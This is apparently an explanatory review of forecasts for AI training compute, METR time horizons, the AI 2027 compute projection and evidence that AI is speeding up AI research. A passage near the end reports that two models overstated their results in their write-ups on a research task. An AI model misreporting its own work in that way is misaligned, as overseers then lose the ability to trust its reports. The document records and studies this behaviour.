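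Even if both systems had failed, the 2028 training run would have used just as many FLOP and lost up to half of its effective compute. Leading models use only some of their parameters for each token, and a model with 8-fold sparsity uses one in eight. The 2028 forecast assumes 30-fold sparsity, which is worth about twice as much effective compute as 8-fold but needs far more memory. With 8-fold sparsity, his rules give a 2028 model of about 75 trillion parameters, which four ordinary Rubin racks could serve.

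The memory limit is also less strict than the calculation suggests. Another reader pointed out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already spreads a single model over 320 chips in 40 servers. He accepts that this works for smaller models, but doubts that much larger ones could run that way without becoming slow or expensive.

Size also affects the price. The cost of reading a user's text depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and the 2028 model would have 7.9 trillion, about 6 times as many as the 2026 model. Rubin should cut the cost of each operation by a factor of about 1.8, so reading the same text would cost a little over 3 times as much. The price might be $33 per million tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5, Anthropic's largest model in mid-2026.

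### Running out of new text

More compute is most useful when the model and its training data grow together. A common rule is that training takes about 6 FLOP for each active parameter and each token. For a model with 8-fold sparsity, he estimates that the best balance is 120 tokens per active parameter. If *N* is the number of active parameters, the 2027 run gives:

**6 × *N* × 120*N* = 6 × 10^27, so *N* ≈ 2.9 trillion parameters, with 350 trillion tokens**

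He assumes that a developer can collect only 200 trillion different tokens, perhaps half of them text and the rest images, video or sound. The run would therefore ideally use 1.75 times as much data as is available, and the shortage grows with each later run. He makes up for it equally with a larger model and repeated data. The square root of 1.75 is 1.32, so the model has 1.32 times as many active parameters as it would with enough data, or 3.8 trillion, and trains on the data 1.32 times.

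| Model of | Tokens wanted | Passes through the data | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 160 trillion | less than 1 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | 350 trillion | 1.3 | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 900 trillion | 2.1 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| 2029 | 1,800 trillion | 2.9 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| 2030 | 2,000 trillion | 3.1 | 26 trillion | 790 trillion |
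| 2031 | 3,000 trillion | 3.9 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

The evidence for the equal split is thin. It comes from a May 2026 paper whose experiments used about 10^19 FLOP, 600 million times less than the 2027 run. Nesov says it is not very convincing at larger scales, though he notes that about five passes is a familiar figure from other work on scarce data.

The stock of 200 trillion tokens is also uncertain. One clue comes from gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model that OpenAI says it trained for 2.1 million H100-hours. Since the model has 5.1 billion active parameters, that implies 94 to 188 trillion training tokens, depending on the number format. But this count includes repeated passes over the same data, so the number of distinct tokens could be much smaller.

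A reader challenged several of these ratios, arguing that leading models are probably sparser than 8-fold and noting that Chinese developers already build much sparser ones. The forecaster replied that Chinese developers do this because they are short of compute and their servers can hold only about a trillion parameters. He added that, for a fixed total size, a model with more active parameters is better, and that high sparsity increases the need for data. The reader found this fairly convincing for the largest models, but said that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have. They may hold large private collections, including code from users on subsidised plans.

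If private data brought the supply to 400 trillion different tokens, the 2027 run would not need to repeat any data, and the 2031 model would train on its data about 2.7 times instead of 3.9.

The same reader also recommended a newer scaling law, Farseer, which predicts that larger models need more tokens per parameter, whereas the older Chinchilla law keeps the ratio roughly constant. He replied that Farseer's experiments stop at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and that he relies on measured ratios and expects them to stay fairly stable. However, his own starting points give the objection some support. Chinchilla's researchers found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Meta found about 40 at 4 × 10^25. The two teams used different data, so something other than scale may explain the rise. If the ratio doubled again, from 120 to 240, the 2027 run would need 490 trillion tokens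 instead of 350 trillion.

### How the slowdown moved

In 2025 he expected growth to slow much earlier. The largest training systems had become 3.55 times as powerful each year since 2022, and he thought this could continue until 2028, when one system would cost $140 billion. By 2030, the same trend would bring the cost to $770 billion, which he thought no company could pay unless AI had become a huge commercial success. After 2028, compute would therefore grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, or about 1.4 times a year. It would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, then take until 2050 to do so again. After a reader argued that chip production would keep rising and Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, he accepted that 2045 was also plausible.

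The 2026 projection is lower for 2028 but has faster growth afterward. The earlier post projected a 5 GW system in 2028 that could train a model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, while the newer one projects 3 GW and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. By late 2025 Nesov had concluded from announced contracts that companies were not planning 5 GW training systems for 2028. For later years he replaced the assumption of flat funding with SemiAnalysis's figures for new capacity. He also switched to 8-bit numbers because Nvidia had designed Rubin to be far faster with them, giving up some 16-bit speed.

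The two projections are close for 2031. Growth of 1.4 times a year from 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 gives about 1.4 × 10^29 in 2031, compared with 2.2 × 10^29 in the newer projection, which is based on less precise operations. The revision therefore changed the estimates for earlier years more than the estimate for 2031.

The 2031 run would still need the money he doubted in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors put the cost of capacity at about $50 billion per gigawatt, so the 11 GW behind the run would cost around $550 billion. A company wouldn't have to charge all of that to training, since it would use the same chips to serve customers for the rest of the year, but it would need enough paying customers to fill them.

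In his later notes, Nesov expects the big slowdown in compute in 2032 or later. He describes model size as growing in tenfold steps, each taking twice as long as the last: 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. He has also raised his 2027 estimate from 30 trillion parameters to 40–60 trillion, partly because OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeno, which seems suited to models of that size.

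### From compute to ability

He estimates what these models might be able to do by comparing gaps between existing ones. The 2028 run has 15 times the compute of the 2026 run. Higher sparsity doubles the gain and the shortage of data takes some of it away, which leaves about 20 times the effective compute. He takes Mythos 5 as the 2026 model and places models with about a twentieth of its compute at roughly the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The 2028 model should therefore be better than Mythos 5 by about as much as Mythos 5 is better than those two. The next gap, from 2028 to 2031, should be about two-thirds as large.

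He later tried a different comparison. Mythos 5 has perhaps 6 times the effective compute of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and the 2031 model would have 300 times that of Mythos 5, equivalent to about three successive 6-fold increases. The first method implies only about 150 times the effective compute of Mythos 5 because, unlike the second, it accounts for the shortage of data.

This conversion is the weakest step in the projection, partly because the developers haven't disclosed the compute of any of these models. Nesov infers it from the models' prices, their release dates and the memory of the chips that serve them, and his inferences change. When GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, he thought it was much smaller than Mythos. Later that year he thought it might have been in the same size class.

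A more basic problem is that models with the same pretraining compute can differ greatly in ability. A test of what OpenAI's models know about different periods suggests that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all started from the same pretraining run, and Nesov considers this strong evidence. GPT-5.1 is far more capable than GPT-4o. If they do share a pretraining run, their pretraining compute was the same and the whole improvement came from later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a computer can check.

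By contrast, OpenAI used much more pretraining compute for GPT-4.5 than for its earlier models, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believes that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The usual defence, made in a comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, is that GPT-4.5 looked weak because it never got the full benefit of reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but it means that a forecast of pretraining compute covers only one of the things that determine a model's capabilities.

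The projection also leaves out better methods, apart from higher sparsity. Nesov thinks forecasters overestimate the effect of better methods over several years, because many improvements help only the models of their time. He compares this to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, but does not end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Another commenter replied that most of the important improvements have kept working at larger scales.

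Nesov has already revised his expectations, even though the hardware schedule has not changed. He had thought that the models of 2027 would be the first that developers could teach almost any engineering skill. After trying OpenAI's Astra 6 in the autumn of 2026, he judged that it was already borderline by that standard. He now expects models to take over the routine work of training their successors about a year earlier than he did before.

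The forecast of ability would be hard to disprove even in 2028, because "as much better as Mythos 5 is than Sonnet 4.5" has no unit. The same two models can be far apart on one test and close on another. A checkable prediction would have to name the tasks and how often the model must succeed at them.

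## OpenAI's spending plan converted into task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used this trend and OpenAI's spending plans to predict when models would reach a one-month time horizon. If the trend continued, they would reach it in 2029. Under OpenAI's plans at the time, its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028, which delayed the predicted date to 2033.

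### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt each task, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

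OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its success rate varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human testers had no background on the tasks, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because a program must be able to check the answers.

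The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, an error that large would shift the date of any milestone by about eight months.

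### Why the time horizon should follow compute

The derivation has three steps. In the first, Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. They also conclude that the relationship is a power law, so that multiplying effective compute by some factor always multiplies the horizon by the same amount, whatever the starting point:

**time horizon ∝ (training compute × gain from better methods)^0.454**

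They estimated the exponent from two families of models. With this value, ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

The second step explains where better methods come from. Researchers find them by running experiments, which use compute. More compute for experiments speeds up the search, but ideas get harder to find as the methods improve:

**growth rate of methods ∝ (experimental compute)^λ ÷ (gain from better methods)^β**

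Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of methods soon settles at λ/β times that rate, because any faster progress would use up the easy ideas and then slow down. Using a closely related model, Ho and Whitfill estimate that this ratio is about 0.95 for OpenAI, so doubling experimental compute makes methods nearly twice as good.

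In the third step, they assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total:

**growth rate of time horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth rate of research compute**

The two numbers multiply to about 0.9. The forecast doesn't rely on them, because Whitfill and colleagues take the ratio directly from historical data. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so the ratio is close to 1. If the ratio is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whatever the ratio's exact value.

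Halving a growth rate here means doubling the doubling time. Suppose compute and the time horizon both double every seven months, and the best model can do two-hour tasks. After three years, both have doubled just over five times, and the horizon is about 70 hours. If compute instead doubles every 14 months and the horizon slows with it, both double only 2.6 times, and the horizon is about 12 hours. Compute would still grow by 80% a year, but the 70-hour model would arrive three years later.

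### The check on Llama and Qwen

The two steady trends are only weak evidence that compute lengthened the time horizon, because OpenAI's staff and budget also grew over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models trained with different amounts of compute but the same methods. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of downloadable models that each come in several sizes.

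If the power law holds, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on other tests. This gave 30 data points covering about a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single slope explained most of the variation within each family and test (R² = 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit).

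The line levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the largest had too little data for its size and wasted some of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns to compute fitted even better, with an R² of 0.972, so the levelling off may be partly real.

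They call the result broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it comes from only two model families and other theories also predict a constant slope. It also tests the wrong stage of training for recent models, because the sizes within each family differ mainly in pretraining. In late 2026 OpenAI published how well its models predict unseen text, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Unless that is an artefact of the measurement, most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning, and the Llama and Qwen models can't show whether those gains follow the same power law.

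### The forecasts

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecast up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018, and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% | 2 years |
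| One-month tasks at 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50%, if returns to compute fall | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time rises from seven months to 21, a milestone one doubling past the slowdown arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings past it arrives seven years late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach one month, and more of them happen after the slowdown.

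The last row of the table uses the curve with falling returns. On that curve, each gain takes more compute than the last, and a company whose compute is growing slowly needs longer to acquire it. The four-year delay is therefore a minimum if returns fall and a maximum if they rise.

OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. Its July 2026 budget implies that spending will grow by about 65% a year after 2026. If each dollar also buys 30% more computing every year, compute will grow 2.1 times a year and double about every 11 months. Task length must double 6.2 times to go from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. On the old trend, it reaches a working month in early 2029. If the doubling time for task length rises to 11 months at the start of 2027, it gets there around the middle of 2030.

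If the model is right, the newer budget removes most of the four-year delay. This estimate assumes that research keeps its share of the budget and that spending rises evenly. If OpenAI spends more of the money early, growth will be slower towards 2030 and the later milestones will slip further.

### Labour, shares and the power law

Whitfill and colleagues assume that only compute limits research. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add researchers to the model, giving labour two-thirds of the weight and assuming that OpenAI's staff keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

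That small difference depends on counting only human staff. By October 2026, Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that the company's latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, but *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar figure, about tenfold, by working backwards from how fast Anthropic's models have improved. If research labour grew tenfold in a year, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by only about a quarter, according to the formula in the appendix. The effect would last only as long as labour kept growing that fast, a rate that human hiring could never sustain.

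The assumption of fixed shares matters less. Suppose training uses a tenth of research compute and grows fivefold each year, while experiments grow 3.3-fold. The correction in the paper's appendix implies that the time horizon would then grow about 14% faster than the simple rule predicts. This can't continue indefinitely, because training would take more than half of all research compute after a little over five years.

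The power law is harder to defend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between human time and difficulty for AI. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

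The trend from 2019 to 2025 includes that easy stretch, so a growth rate measured over those years will be somewhat too high for the harder tasks that follow, and the forecast dates will be somewhat too early. But Fithian found that the relationship was close to a straight line outside that range, so a power law may be a reasonable approximation for tasks longer than half an hour.

### What happened in 2026

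The time horizon became harder to measure just as it became possible to test the forecast. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error that had inflated models' horizons, especially those of recent models. The correction lowered the recent values by up to 20%, and METR (2026) warned that such statistical choices mattered more as models solved most of the tasks. In May it added a result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the model's 80% horizon as about four hours.

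*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new measurements on much longer tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time on METR's earlier chart at four months and reports that growth has stayed exponential on tasks whose answers a program can check. The models did worse at designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of their designs useful, although the newest models had improved from clearly below the required standard to borderline above it within a year.

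Naam also reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If task length had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026. Todd extrapolated his figure from an index of test scores, but if it is right, the models can complete tasks three to four times as long as the trend predicts.

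Horizons are far shorter on actual work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, one thirty-third of what the test scores would predict. The month-long tasks in the forecast are test tasks, so a model that can do them may still fail at a month of ordinary work.

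Progress on OpenAI's internal tasks was still fast. In March the agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded on 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of the tasks they could do at about that success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

### More compute or better use of it

A second measure of pace is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is one data point. Individual scores can also change after they are first reported. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166, and its later rise to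 169 is more than half of Fable's lead.

According to Naam, five points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has tested. The trend of 14 points a year since late 2024 therefore implies a doubling about every four months, which agrees with METR's chart. Fable 5.2 is ahead of that pace.

If the time horizon simply followed compute, that pace would require compute to grow about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the old trend. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and Epoch AI expected about fourfold growth in 2026. On a logarithmic scale, those growth rates would explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Most of the acceleration since 2024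 therefore seems to come from getting more ability out of each unit of compute.

The most detailed evidence on the cause of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

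That finding doesn't refute Whitfill and colleagues, because in their model compute used for experiments also drives progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. When he counts the added compute separately, the share of the acceleration due to AI falls below half.

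Compute growth alone is unlikely to explain the full 1.9-fold acceleration. A company whose research compute had been growing 3.3 times a year would need it to grow almost ten times a year. Anthropic's total compute grew 5.7 times in 2025, and outside forecasts expected its power capacity to grow 3.6 times in 2026. Anthropic could have moved chips from serving customers to research, but probably not enough for its research compute to grow almost tenfold in a year.

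The conclusion changes if the acceleration was smaller. METR's estimate of it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Under the proportional rule, compute would then need to grow 5.3-fold a year, about what Anthropic achieved in 2025. METR also raises the possibility, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

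Some of the apparent gain per unit of compute comes from the chips. Whitfill and colleagues count compute in FLOP, but a reasoning model learns by generating many attempts at a problem, and how fast it can do this depends heavily on memory. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold to date rose 2.6 times, while their estimated capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6 times, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates. In one check, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half its estimated capacity. The gain will also be hard to repeat, because Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 has eight times the agent capacity of the older H200, while the next chip, Vera Rubin, should have only about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

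## The AI 2027 compute forecast and the case that software outruns hardware

Whitfill and colleagues tie growth in AI ability to growth in compute, an approach that works only while people do most of the research. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined what would happen if AI took over that research. In their scenario, a leading American company hands first its programming and then its research to AI systems, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

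The AI Futures Project published a hardware forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), with its AI 2027 scenario. Dean projected that the leading company's compute would roughly double during 2027, from 7 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. Over the same months, AI would go from making research 4 times as fast to making it 2,000 times as fast, with almost all of that acceleration coming from software.

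### The chip schedule and its record

Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25 times a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Each year, chips would deliver 1.35 times as much performance per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He thought silicon wafers would be plentiful until 2027, because AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023. Memory and packaging were the limits. Suppliers could double capacity for both every year, but newer designs are harder to make, which reduced growth in chip area to 1.65 times a year. Europe 2031 later based much of its own projection on this forecast.

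Dean then estimated who would use the chips. He projected that rising revenue would let the leading company (OpenAI, in his example) increase its share of the world's compute from about 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% by the end of 2027.

| | Forecast, April 2025 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | about 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 52–60 million |
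| Leader's average compute in 2025 | 1 million | about 0.9 million |
| Leader's average compute in 2026 | 4 million | 3.3–3.8 million |
| Leader's share of world compute, late 2026 | 14% | 9–13% |
| Leader's compute spending in 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion |
| Leader's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | about $50 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent, 2025 | 750 watts | about 1,090 watts |

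The 2026 estimates are extrapolations. The world total assumes the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3 during the year, and OpenAI's average assumes steady growth to between 5.5 and 7 million H100-equivalents.

Dean's forecast was close for OpenAI's compute and revenue but too low for the world's total compute. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. His starting figure for the end of 2024 was too high, which made the error in 2025 look smaller. Anthropic has also passed OpenAI in revenue, so the company he used as his example may no longer be the leader.

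His largest error was in electricity. The last row of the table compares his figure with the IT power of OpenAI's fleet. At that fleet's efficiency, the 10 GW he expected the leader to have in December 2027 would run about 9 million H100-equivalents instead of 15 to 20 million. Newer chips will close part of the gap.

### Moving chips to experiments

Dean called his production forecast informed, but described the split of the leader's compute as a best guess.

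| Use of the leader's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

For 2025 he put 68% of the leader's compute into research and training. OpenAI actually spent about half of its compute budget that way.

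The 6% of compute for AI researchers would be enough to run 600,000 copies of a model in late 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. On 1,000 of the specialised chips Dean imagined for 2027, it could run 440,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Dean kept the share at 6% because additional copies would have too few chips for experiments.

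In the scenario, therefore, experiments do limit research, and the company gets around the limit partly by moving chips to experiments. In 2026 experiments use 6% of 4 million H100-equivalents, or 240,000. By late 2027 they use 35% of 15 million, 22 times as much, although the whole fleet has grown less than fourfold. A company can make that shift only once, and it has to give up customers to do it.

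The rest of the speed-up has to come from better research. Dean expected the best model to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. A smaller model needs less compute for each token, so the same chips can support more research.

### A simple model of the feedback

Algorithmic progress was fast even before AI systems helped much. According to the online reference *Compute & Hardware*, Epoch AI has estimated that the algorithmic efficiency of language models doubles every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency multiplies by 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

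Suppose researchers find a method that halves the compute a model needs. The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they find further improvements. Let *r* be the number of further doublings in efficiency that eventually follow from doubling the number of researchers. The original doubling leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the gains add up to a fixed total:

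**total doublings = 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)**

If *r* is 1 or more, the gains never run out, and progress continues until it meets some other limit.

Ho and Whitfill's ratio of 0.95 for OpenAI gives a starting value for *r*. It describes what extra experiments achieve, so using it here assumes that AI researchers can fully replace experiments. If the company instead has a fixed number of chips for experiments, and labour has two-thirds of the weight in research (as in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix), experiments are a partial bottleneck and *r* falls to 0.63.

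| | *r* | Total doublings | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compute bottleneck | 0.95 | 20 | about a million times |
| Partial bottleneck | 0.63 | 2.7 | 6.6 times |
| Strict bottleneck | 0 | 1 | 2 times |

Without a bottleneck, the result is very sensitive to *r*. At 0.8 the total is 5 doublings, or 32 times, and at 1.05 it grows without limit. Nobody can measure *r* accurately enough to tell these cases apart. The formula also doesn't show how long the gains would take, and it leaves out the new chips the company will keep buying.

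### Whether researchers can replace chips

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. The partial bottleneck in the table assumes a value of exactly 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity from data on four AI developers between 2014 and 2024. Its basic model gave about 2.6, but the estimate fell to about zero after accounting for the growing size of experiments on leading models. The same data can support either side, depending on whether small experiments reveal what will work in a large model.

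Work other than coding can be a bottleneck, just as chips can. In the LessWrong discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, a reader considered a company where half the work isn't coding. If code can't replace that other work, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the company's output. Companies may still write far more than twice as much code, because faster coding lets them test more ideas, but they might not find good ideas any more often.

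Naam argues in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to *r*, then *r* is now 0.1 to 0.2, and each doubling from outside leads to at most another quarter of a doubling. He still expects very fast progress, and says he could be wrong.

OpenAI's data give some support to the view that compute is scarce. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the rise came with more compute and more use of coding agents. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In a later survey, it asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months and, separately, how much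 of their team's staff. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. This suggests they find compute harder to spare than colleagues, though hypothetical answers are weak evidence.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

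### How much research AI can do

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If work that had taken 26% of everyone's time now took none, and the rest couldn't speed up, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain is larger if AI also helps with the other 74%, as Anthropic's staff report it does.

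The best evidence that AI can reduce the compute needed for experiments comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* compared its results with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute, so it could get the same result with about 43% of the chip time. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute takes seven or eight months to double. If the result holds for the larger experiments that developers run, improvements in AI judgement are easing the compute bottleneck faster than new chips are.

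AI systems do much worse when they have to invent something. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

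AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. They dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, though they knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The unspent money suggests that the agents lacked judgement more than resources, so more compute would not obviously have helped.

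People also supplied the central ideas for OpenAI's recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited every key idea to a person. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people.

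### What caused the acceleration

The strongest evidence for the feedback is Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, about 80% of which METR attributed to AI assistance. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR rejected a burst of hiring, a new source of data and one big discovery as explanations. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but none would explain why it has lasted so long.

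The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that does not depend on AI helping with research. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI should now be speeding up a second time.

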